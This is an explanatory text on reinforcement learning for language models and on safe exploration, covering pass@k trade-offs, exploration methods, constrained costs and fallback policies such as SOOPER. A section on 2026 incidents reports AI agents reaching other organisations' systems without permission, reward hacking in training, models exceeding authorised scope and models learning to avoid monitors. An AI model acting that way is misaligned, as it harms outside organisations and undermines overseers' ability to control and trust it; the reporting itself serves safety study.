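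Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k, because pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt and pass@k is the expected share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and training raises the success probability on one from 0.3 to 0.8 but lowers it on the other from 0.01 to 0.0005. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 40%. Average pass@256 falls from 96% to 56%, because the model was already almost certain to solve the first problem within 256 attempts and is now unlikely to solve the second.

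Two studies from the summer of 2026 measured both quantities before and after GRPO. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on about 7,500 competition problems. Zhou trained the general model Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems from Omni-MATH.

| Study | Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
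|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% |
| Zhou | Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 25.1% | 69.1% → 68.3% |
| Zhou | MATH-500 | 34.5% → 74.1% | 96.2% → 97.2% |

Pass@1 rose in all four cases, while pass@256 fell in three and rose in one. The drop on AIME 2025 is only two problems out of 30. The drop Zhou reports on Omni-MATH is about the size of the variation between training runs, though all three runs ended below the base model. Chen and colleagues found larger losses with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare answers within a group. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, it lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%.

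Average scores can hide new abilities, so Chen and colleagues also tracked which individual problems a model could solve during standard RLVR. Of 976 problems in three benchmarks, the base model had solved 711 at least once in 256 attempts and failed on the other 265. After two passes through the training data, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. After 20 passes, it solved 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

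Some of these changes are sampling noise. If a problem's true success probability stays the same and the two rounds of sampling produce one correct answer in total, that answer is equally likely to appear in either round. If they produce five, there is a 3% chance that all five appear in the second round. Only three of the 38 gained problems had five or more correct answers after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more before it. Noise alone would produce gains and losses equally often, so most of the losses must be real, but there is much less evidence that the gains are.

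It is also hard to say what the base model could not do, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Even if 256 attempts all fail, the success probability could be as high as 1.2% (a 95% upper limit). Nor does a correct final answer prove that the reasoning was sound. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Both studies also drew each token only from the most probable candidates that together made up 95% of the probability. An answer that needs a less probable token can therefore be missing from the samples even though the model gives it some probability.

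Chen and colleagues attribute some of the early gains in pass@1 from RLVR to better presentation of answers rather than better mathematics, because the base model scored higher on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer from any marked box in the response. The dispute is still open, and these experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters on mathematics, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

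### Why solvable problems are lost

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to *overtraining*. Raising a problem's success probability p by a small amount raises its pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 256, this is 256 when p is zero but less than a trillionth when p is 1/8. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts on average is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256. It can still make the model repeat the solutions it already favours and abandon others, a loss of variety called *diversity collapse*. In the main experiment, the share of training weight on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

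Zhou instead looks at the base model's probability of a correct answer. If it is high, training sees many correct answers and reinforces them. If it is practically zero, the model could hardly solve the problem to begin with. The problems at risk are those in between. Most of their groups contain no correct answer and so provide no signal to preserve the rare correct solution. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same network and can make that solution rarer. This account fits the no-signal calculation, but Zhou did not track the process during training.

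To test where the losses occur, Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's success rate. In the at-risk group, the base model had less than a 10% chance of solving a problem in one attempt but more than a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO reduced pass@256 in this group by 39 points on average. However, the counts behind this result are hard to reconcile. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in the at-risk group but only 201 among all problems, which is impossible if both figures cover the same set.

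The two explanations led to opposite treatments of problems on which all eight answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues concentrate training on them. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, starts from a uniform prior over each problem's success probability, updates it on the eight results, and calculates the expected gain in pass@16 from a small improvement. The resulting weight is 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. The weighted training update leaves out problems with more successes. The model can still learn from a group with no successes because the method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. This makes those answers less probable and shifts probability to answers the model has not tried.

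Zhou's method limits how much training changes the policy on such problems. It samples eight answers to each problem from the base model, and if none is correct, it replaces the reward with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the base model. Otherwise, it uses ordinary GRPO.

Both methods improved on ordinary training. On Omni-MATH, Zhou's method reached 29.0% at pass@1 and 73.0% at pass@256, above both the base model and GRPO. A KL penalty on every problem, tried in a single run, reached only 23.8% and 70.3%. On OlympiadBench, Chen and colleagues' method raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%, less than GRPO's 39.6%, and left pass@256 at 78.5%. Chen and colleagues ran each method only once. Both methods reduce the pressure to repeat a few favoured solutions, and this may matter more than how they treat the hardest problems.

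### When a poor base model traps training

Losing rare solutions is a problem of too little reward. Training can also settle on a bad solution when rewards are plentiful, as Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, proved in February. In their example, the prompt is the number 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more numbers, each 1 or 2. A program checks the result:

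| Prompt | Model writes 1, 1 | Model writes 2, 2 | Model writes one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| 2 | accepted | rejected | rejected |

Writing 1 twice always succeeds, and writing 2 twice succeeds half the time. Suppose the base model writes 1 with probability p at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds when the next number is also 1, which has probability p. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds only when the next number is 2 and the prompt was 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 is therefore the better choice only if

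p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3.

Barzilai and colleagues call the ratio of these two success probabilities the *task-advantage ratio*. Training makes a step more probable when its ratio is above 1 and less probable when it is below 1. For p = 0.4, writing 1 first succeeds 40% of the time and writing 2 first succeeds 30% of the time, so training makes 1 more probable and the overall success rate climbs to 100%. For p = 0.3, writing 1 first succeeds 30% of the time and writing 2 first succeeds 35% of the time, so training makes 2 more probable. This also makes a second 2 more likely, which strengthens the preference. The model stops using the solution that always works, but its success rate still rises from 33.5% to 50%, so a developer who watches the reward would see steady progress in both cases.

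The result is exact only for infinitely large batches. It also assumes that the model trains only on accepted answers, without a KL penalty, and chooses among fixed skills. Even so, it shows that a model can try the right solution 9% of the time and still learn to avoid it.

The same paper explains when a good base model makes long chains of reasoning learnable. If each correct step always raises the chance of final success by at least a fixed proportion, the number of training rounds needed grows with the square of the chain's length. This can happen when a partly wrong chain still sometimes leads to the right answer, so each correction helps even if other steps are still wrong. In other tasks, a correct step helps only if all the others are correct too. Barzilai and colleagues give the example of finding which of d binary digits determine whether a result is positive or negative. With a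 base model that picks steps at random, the advantage of each correct step is one part in 2ᵈ⁻¹, or 1 in 524,288 for 20 digits. This is much like opening the lock by guessing, except that wrong guesses are also rewarded half the time.

### Redistributing attempts within the base model's range

One way to find rare solutions is to change which policy the KL penalty favours. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, multiply the base policy by a guide function q before calculating the penalty. The best policy then becomes

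π*(x) ∝ q(x) π_base(x) exp(r(x)/β),

so an answer with a larger q gets more probability at the same reward. In the most successful version, q grows at points where the model is very uncertain about the next token, because several lines of reasoning may branch off there. The factor is the same for every continuation from such a point, so it favours answers with many open choices along the way rather than any particular unusual choice. If one answer passes through 20 more such points than another, with a factor of 1.2 at each, its relative odds rise 38-fold.

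Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B lightly to standardise its answers, then trained it in several ways. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, the AMC competition of 2023, and the hardest problems of MATH-500:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with the usual penalty, D(learned‖base) | 26.6% | 71.4% |
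| GRPO with the reverse penalty, D(base‖learned) | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Dropping the penalty produced the highest training reward but lower test scores than keeping it. With the usual penalty, pass@256 ended slightly above its starting point. This suggests that the declines in the other two studies, which both trained without a penalty, are not inevitable. SAGE did best on both measures, but its lead over the reverse penalty at pass@256 is only 0.2 points, far less than the variation between seeds. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already trained to reason at length, pass@64 still fell with SAGE, from 77.8% to 77.4%.

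There is some evidence that SAGE recovers unusual reasoning. In a keyword search of correct solutions to AIME problems, proofs by contradiction made up 0.7% before training, 0.8% after GRPO and 3.3% after SAGE. The base model could already write such proofs but rarely did. SAGE cannot produce an answer that has zero probability under the base model, because multiplying zero by q still gives zero. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion needs an enormous q before training is likely to sample it.

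### Guidance from outside

A hint can make a rare solution common enough for the model to find during training. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee et al., 2026) presents NudgeRL, a method that adds a short hint, such as "Pythagorean theorem", to some of the training prompts. A small language model writes two hints per problem and doesn't have to solve the problem itself. If a hint raises the probability of success from 1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight answers with none correct falls from 92% to 66%. An extra term in the training objective then teaches the model to give the successful answers without the hint.

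On five mathematics benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 averaged 40.2% at pass@1 before training. NudgeRL raised this to 48.9% with eight answers per problem. GRPO reached 45.4% with eight answers, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64. NudgeRL needed about a third as much computing as GRPO with 32 answers. Randomly chosen hints worked better than the top-ranked hints, probably because they led the model to try more varied approaches.

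Cai and colleagues went further and supplied whole solutions. Their *boundary-aware curriculum* repeats three stages. The first samples up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the student model rarely or never solves. A stronger teacher model then writes worked solutions for 20 to 43 of these problems, and the student learns to imitate them. Finally, GRPO trains the student on problems of suitable difficulty. If most problems are still too hard, this stage includes easier ones so that enough groups of answers contain both right and wrong ones.

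After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters was 9.8 points above the base models and 10.3 points above ordinary RLVR. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts (counting each model's failures separately), and the trained models left 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 that the base models had solved. The ratio of gains to losses was six to one, compared with one to four in Chen and colleagues' experiment without a teacher. The studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the idea that a few outside examples can extend what a model explores.

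With Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RLVR reached a higher pass@256 than the full method on AIME 2025 (36.7% against 33.3%) and MATH-500 (96.4% against 94.8%). Cai and colleagues compared the full method only with the base models and ordinary RLVR, so their results don't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the choice of problems. The pass@1 results are less reliable than the pass@256 results because two tables report different figures. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, for instance, one gives 63.9% after training and the other 46.1%.

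Some of the base scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, another model trained to reason at length, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% of them within 256 attempts. In the SAGE experiments, the comparable DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 23% of AIME problems in one attempt. Cai and colleagues' evaluation may have cut off long answers or failed to recognise correct ones. If so, the curriculum could have taught models to finish and present their answers as well as to solve new problems. The method also needs a teacher that can solve problems the student cannot. For problems that no available model can solve, a developer would have to get examples from people or rely on hints.

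## Why learning by trial and error conflicts with safety

A good guide to exploration reduces the number of failed attempts, but a single failure can still do lasting damage. Suppose two robots learn to go round the seedlings, one from couriers and the other by driving through the bed 200 times and receiving a penalty each time. Their final policies are equally safe, but the second robot destroyed the bed while learning. A safe final policy is enough when training happens in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage. Training in a real courtyard also requires safe exploration, which means staying within a safety limit while learning.

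### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most guarantees about learning assume that every mistake is recoverable. Formally, they assume an *ergodic* decision process, in which some policy leads from any state to any other with probability 1. Restarting gives episodic methods much the same protection, since the robot begins each episode at A whatever it did in the last one.

Two states are enough to show what happens without this assumption. The robot starts in the courtyard, where patrolling earns 1/2 per step. There is also a gate, and the robot does not know which of two worlds it is in:

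| World | Patrolling | Taking the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | earns 1/2 | earns 1 and leads back to the courtyard |
| Trap | earns 1/2 | leads to the street, where the robot earns 0 forever |

The worlds look identical until the robot takes the gate, so the probability q that it does so within the first T/2 of T steps is the same in both. In the trap world, a robot that takes the gate this early loses 1/2 per step for at least T/2 steps, so its expected regret is at least qT/4. In the shortcut world, a robot that does not take it this early loses 1/2 on each of the first T/2 steps, so its expected regret is at least (1 − q)T/4. These bounds add up to T/4, so the expected regret is at least T/8 in one of the worlds. Expected regret therefore grows linearly with T in at least one world, whatever method the robot uses.

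If someone carries the robot back after ten steps on the street, the difficulty disappears, because the robot can then find out which world it is in with one try and lose at most 5.

A prior gives the robot a basis for choosing, but it does not make the choice safe. If the robot assigns probability p to being in the trap world, taking the gate is worth an average of 1 − p per step and patrolling is worth 1/2, so a robot that maximises expected return will take the gate even with a 49% chance of never coming back.

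### An agent that must try everything

Low regret requires an agent to do nearly as well as the best policy from the start. A more modest aim is *asymptotic optimality*, which requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. A robot stuck on the street meets this requirement, because no policy does better there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this aim is dangerous.

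They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an environment can contain traps, depend on the whole past and never restart. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and V is the expected discounted future reward, scaled so that full reward forever counts as 1. A policy π is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

V*(history) − V^π(history) → 0 with probability 1,

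where V* is the best value achievable after that history. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

The theorem also requires a "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's value in the real environment does not approach 1. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. The agent has access to an event if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability.

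If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. Cohen and colleagues call this inability incapacitation. It would matter little for a chess program but would be a severe loss for a person or an autopilot, since even a pen gives a person some means of self-harm.

The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, and the agent has tried a plan there n times and will never try it again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one, except that one more try brings full reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, because they differ only after the try it never makes. The best value in that situation is always 1 in the second environment, but the agent keeps getting the lower value of the real one, so it is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment. To be asymptotically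 optimal in both, it must try the plan again, and the same argument applies after every further try.

If each try destroys the robot with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and did not test it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

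The result for weakly optimal agents is slightly milder. Either the agent is destroyed, or the times when it could be destroyed become too rare to make up a steady share of its time. The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that recognises it will receive near-perfect reward forever could stop exploring. But the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, one of which uses a form of posterior sampling, try everything even where the assumption fails.

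The theorem gives no time scale, so an agent might survive for longer than anyone needs it. It also concerns agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, whereas real learners rule out most of them from the start, and their developers eventually stop the training. The theorem is therefore a poor way to predict what will happen to any particular system, but it means that no exploration rule can guarantee both eventual optimality in every environment and survival in dangerous ones.

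### Agents that settle for less

The theorem does not apply to agents that need not become optimal eventually. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, can stop exploring permanently. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that chooses between two actions. The first always earns 1/2. The second earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the prior gives a probability of 1/2 that this step never comes. If γ = 0.9 and values are scaled so that earning 1 at every step is worth 1, trying the second action at the first step is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failure at step 100, the probability that the second action will ever earn 1 is 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore never tries it again, even if it would earn 1 from step 101 on.

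Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the actions with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers. In a simple simulated environment with traps, Mentee did better than both a weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

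Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, a wrong belief could still lead it into a trap, because the guarantee covers long-run performance. Letting the mentor veto actions would disrupt the agent less, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that a veto would be enough in complex environments. A mentor might never carry out an elaborate and dangerous plan herself, yet fail to recognise the danger when the agent begins one.

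### Separate costs and budgets

Designers often want to limit a particular harm regardless of how much reward it brings. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget d to the usual reward. The task is then to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits this framework to a 1999 work by Altman.

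The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that this rarely guarantees anything, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty, as it did in some of the driving rewards. Suppose the robot can deliver by a fast route, which earns 10 and ends in a collision 1% of the time, or by a slow route, which earns 7 and ends in a collision 0.1% of the time. The designer will accept collisions in at most 0.5% of deliveries. With a penalty of 100 per collision, the fast route earns an average of 9 per delivery and the slow route 6.9, so the robot always takes the fast route and collides twice as often as she allows.

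The robot always takes the fast route if the penalty is below 333⅓ and always takes the slow route if it is above. If the rewards for deliveries double, this threshold rises to about 667, but the 0.5% limit needs no change. The best policy within that limit takes the fast route 44% of the time and earns 8.3 on average. No penalty makes this mixture the single best policy, since even at exactly 333⅓ it only ties with all other mixtures.

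Any budget above zero permits some harm, here one collision in 200 deliveries, and it limits the average harm across runs rather than the harm in any single run. The agent must also estimate future harm, and those estimates can be as wrong as its estimates of reward.

Costs also give a more precise measure of recoverability. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates the lowest discounted future cost that any policy could achieve from each state. If this cost is within the budget, the state belongs to a safe set, and every state in that set has at least one action that keeps the future cost within the budget. Suppose each step on the street costs 1 and γ = 0.9. If the robot can never leave, the future cost is 10, so a budget of 5 excludes the street. If someone fetches the robot after three steps, the cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the street is in the safe set.

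But the agent can calculate this set only if it knows where its actions lead. In the problem that *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes, the agent starts without knowing the transitions, rewards or costs, and observes an action's cost only after taking it. The budget then defines a safe final policy but not a safe way to find one. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore makes the common assumption that the agent begins with a safe baseline policy. The SOOPER algorithm also relies on a cautious fallback policy.

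### Who writes the cost function?

Someone still has to write the cost function, so part of the original problem remains. A designer who forgot the seedlings when writing the reward can forget them again when writing the cost. The robot will then drive through the bed and stay within its budget, because doing so adds no cost. It can also exploit a flawed cost signal just as it exploits a flawed reward. For example, if the cost comes from a bump sensor at the front, the robot can reverse into things without incurring any cost.

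Separating the cost from the reward makes the designer's job easier. She no longer has to decide how many deliveries a collision is worth, and she can reuse the cost function when the task changes. But she must still think of each harm and find a way to detect it.

Some researchers try to learn the constraints instead. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) and *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* both infer them from demonstrations of people's behaviour. Such demonstrations provide no evidence about harms that the person had no reason to go near, as with the vase far from the person's path.

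### Agents on real systems in 2026

In 2026, language model agents reached other organisations' computer systems without permission, some during tests and at least one during training. Tests measure what a model has already learned, while a model in training is still exploring, and rewards for what it tries change its later behaviour. So only an incident during training is directly a failure of safe exploration.

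In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI models reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists the systems as those of the AI model host Hugging Face and four unnamed services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in an outside evaluator's tests and another in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

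The September incident happened during training. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that the model reached a public chatbot during a training task.

Incidents in tests can still originate in training. The campaign group Not For Private Gain claims in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that the problem behind the July incident began two months earlier, in models OpenAI was training. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to its own incidents, though it does not consider them the only cause. It suspects this partly because a model it deliberately trained on 80 hackable tasks later attacked systems in simulations.

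Both companies paused some reinforcement learning:

| Company | What it paused | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after July | Training of its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Pause over by 18 August, but the largest planned run was still on hold |
| OpenAI, after September | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some tasks were still on hold |

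The first row comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the last from Anthropic's post of 31 August. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement on the second pause, and the dates in that statement imply that the pause began on 20 September. Neither company stopped all its research. InfoCom reports that Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, but Anthropic described that decision as independent of any safety incidents.

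Developers can undo some mistakes in training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. But restoring an earlier copy does not undo what an agent has done to someone else's computer. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

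A model that behaves safely after training could still have caused harm during training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. These figures are OpenAI's own, and they cover only the finished models.

A model that loses reward during training whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the monitor in its training tasks to avoid encouraging this. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

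In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that frontier training should have no live internet access. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain then how the model will behave. Isolation in effect restores the assumption that mistakes are recoverable, since developers can reset a sealed environment, but only if it stays sealed. Before training resumed in October, OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out and fixed the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

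## Exploring safely with a cautious fallback policy

### Actions that were bad in every earlier task

A robot that has learned to deliver parcels to four doors in a courtyard has also learned that driving into walls never helps. But when it starts on a fifth door, ordinary random exploration drives it into the walls again. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) carries such knowledge over to the new task. The method assumes that the tasks share states, actions and transitions and differ only in their rewards.

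For each known task, their method measures how much worse an action a is than the best action in the same state:

w(s, a) = |Q*(s, a) − max Q*(s, b)| / |max Q*(s, b)|,

where Q* is the highest expected return available after an action and the maximum is over all actions b. The method averages w over the tasks and multiplies the average by a measure of how evenly w is spread among them. If the product exceeds a threshold, the action counts as undesirable.

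The method then calculates the reward for each undesirable action by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q*(s, a). These rewards form a new reward function, which is zero for all other actions. The value function trained on it is the prior. In the new task, the robot checks 95% of its random exploratory moves against the prior. If a move has a below-average value, the robot draws another.

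If one of four possible moves is unsafe and the prior always recognises it, the robot makes unsafe exploratory moves 5% as often as it would without the prior. If the prior recognises it 90% of the time, the robot makes them 18% as often. In a gridworld with obstacles, an agent with a prior learned from four earlier destinations collided less and earned more reward while learning a fifth than the same algorithm did without the prior. However, the agent had to learn the first four without this protection.

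An action that was bad in every earlier task may be necessary in a new one. Suppose pushing against a door never worked in the first four tasks, but doors in the fifth task open when pushed. The robot now tries pushing in 1.25% of its exploratory moves instead of 25%. If the route has three such doors, random exploration gets through all three 8,000 times less often. Karimpanal and colleagues note that wrongly rejecting a safe action only slows learning, and they leave some moves unchecked so that every action remains possible.

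The test can also count an action as undesirable even if it was the best choice in half the known tasks. If w is 1 in two tasks and 0 in the other two, the product is 0.46, which is above the gridworld's threshold of 0.35. Changes to the environment also cause problems. When the researchers moved most obstacles two squares up and two to the right, the old prior was a slightly worse starting point for learning a new one than no prior.

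### Handing control to a backup policy

This prior only makes bad actions rarer, but a backup policy can take over before the robot takes a dangerous action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a method called SAILR that does this. It estimates how much the probability of failure would increase if the robot took the proposed action before switching to the backup policy, rather than switching immediately. If the increase exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.

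Suppose η is 0.1 percentage points and the backup policy would fail 2% of the time. An action that raises the probability of failure to 5% triggers a takeover. But if a walking robot is already falling and the backup policy would fail 90% of the time, the learner may try any action that raises that probability by no more than 0.1 percentage points. A rule that blocked every action with a high probability of failure would block everything in that situation.

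During training, a takeover ends the episode for the learner, with a reward of −1. The learner therefore learns to avoid takeovers, and developers can eventually remove the backup policy. Wagener and colleagues proved that the final policy on its own is almost as safe as the backup policy if training comes close to the optimum. The threshold applies at every step, so its effect accumulates. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 percentage points can raise the probability of failure by up to 10 percentage points.

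With this protection, the learner never sees what would have happened without a takeover. Apart from errors in training, its loss compared with the best policy is at most 2P/(1 − γ), where P is the probability that the best policy would trigger a takeover. With rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 2P times the highest possible return. If P is 1%, the loss is at most 2% of that return. If P is 50%, the bound equals the whole return and so guarantees nothing.

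### How SOOPER explores

SOOPER, short for "Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL", also uses takeovers but tries to make them unnecessary as it learns more about the environment. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, designed it for tasks with a cost function and a budget d for the expected discounted cost of an episode. It works as follows:

1. The designer trains a cautious policy in a simulator or on old data. This is the fallback.
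2. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Before each action, the agent estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback for the rest of the episode. It adds a penalty for each uncertain prediction along the way, which makes the estimate pessimistic.
4. If the cost so far plus this estimate reaches d, the fallback takes over until the end of the episode.
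5. After the episode, the agent updates its model with the new data and uses simulated episodes to train a better policy.

Suppose a delivery robot incurs a cost of 0.5 for each step within a metre of a pedestrian. The budget is 2 and γ = 0.9. The learned policy heads down a crowded passage, while the fallback would return to a wide path. The estimates for this run are:

| Step | Discounted cost so far | Predicted cost of the action and then the fallback | Uncertainty penalty | Total | In control |
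|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.00 | Learned policy |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.58 | Learned policy |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 2.17 | Fallback |

The robot passes close to a pedestrian at steps 0 and 1. At step 2, the fallback takes over because another step down the passage could take the total over the budget of 2. The robot can still retreat within the budget because the check at step 1 included the cost of retreating afterwards, which gave a total of 1.58. Each check ensures that the robot will still be able to retreat within the budget after its next action.

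Much of the estimate at step 2 comes from the uncertainty penalty. If data from later episodes reduces this penalty from 0.8 to 0.2, the total for the same action falls to 0.95 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 1.68, and the robot may continue.

When the fallback takes over in a simulated episode, the episode ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have earned from there. If the fallback would earn 5 and a policy that stays within the budget without it would earn 7, training favours the second policy, but without the severe penalty for takeovers that a fixed reward of −1 might impose. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs stayed high in two tasks because the agent received no signal that its plans would trigger the fallback.

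The agent also receives a bonus in simulation for visiting states where its model is uncertain. Like other exploration bonuses, this encourages it to look for reward. It also makes more policies available, because data from an uncertain state lowers the penalty there, so actions that previously failed the check may pass it. Earlier methods often explored first, without regard to reward, and learned the task afterwards, so they could perform poorly throughout the first phase.

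### What the theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. With the same probability, total regret over N episodes, compared with the best policy that stays within the budget, is at most of the order of

Γ^(7/2) √N.

Here Γ measures how much the agent's data can reveal about the dynamics, the rule by which actions change the state. The regret per episode approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, as it does for very smooth dynamics. The theorems rest on these assumptions:

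- Random disturbances to the next state are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change gradually with the state and action, and the designer knows the maximum rates of change.
- The dynamics have limited complexity, again with a known limit. (Technically, they have a bounded norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)
- The true dynamics lie within the model's range of uncertainty in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ.
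- The fallback stays within the budget from the starting states under every model that is plausible at the outset. From every state, its expected cost is also no higher than that of the best policy.
- The fallback's actions follow a truncated normal distribution. The best policy also spreads its probability over a range of actions, and its expected cost is strictly below the budget.
- Each episode ends with a reset to a new starting state.

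The main proofs also treat the reward and cost functions as known, though Wendl and colleagues outline an extension to learned ones.

The fallback must be at least as safe as the best policy from every state, which is a hard requirement to meet. A designer can test the fallback from the usual starting states, but exploration may take the robot to places where nobody has tested it. For example, the fallback might be more dangerous than the best policy in a narrow passage that the robot never entered in the simulator.

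The program used in the experiments only approximates the theory. It trains several neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. These predictions can be similar even in situations none of the networks was trained on, as with the ensembles that all predicted zero reward in unvisited places. The uncertainty penalty is then too small, and a dangerous action can pass the check. In one task, a larger penalty weight made SOOPER stay within the budget more consistently, with little loss of reward. But a designer who tunes this weight on a real robot may discover that it is too low only when the robot exceeds its budget.

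### Experiments in simulation and on a race car

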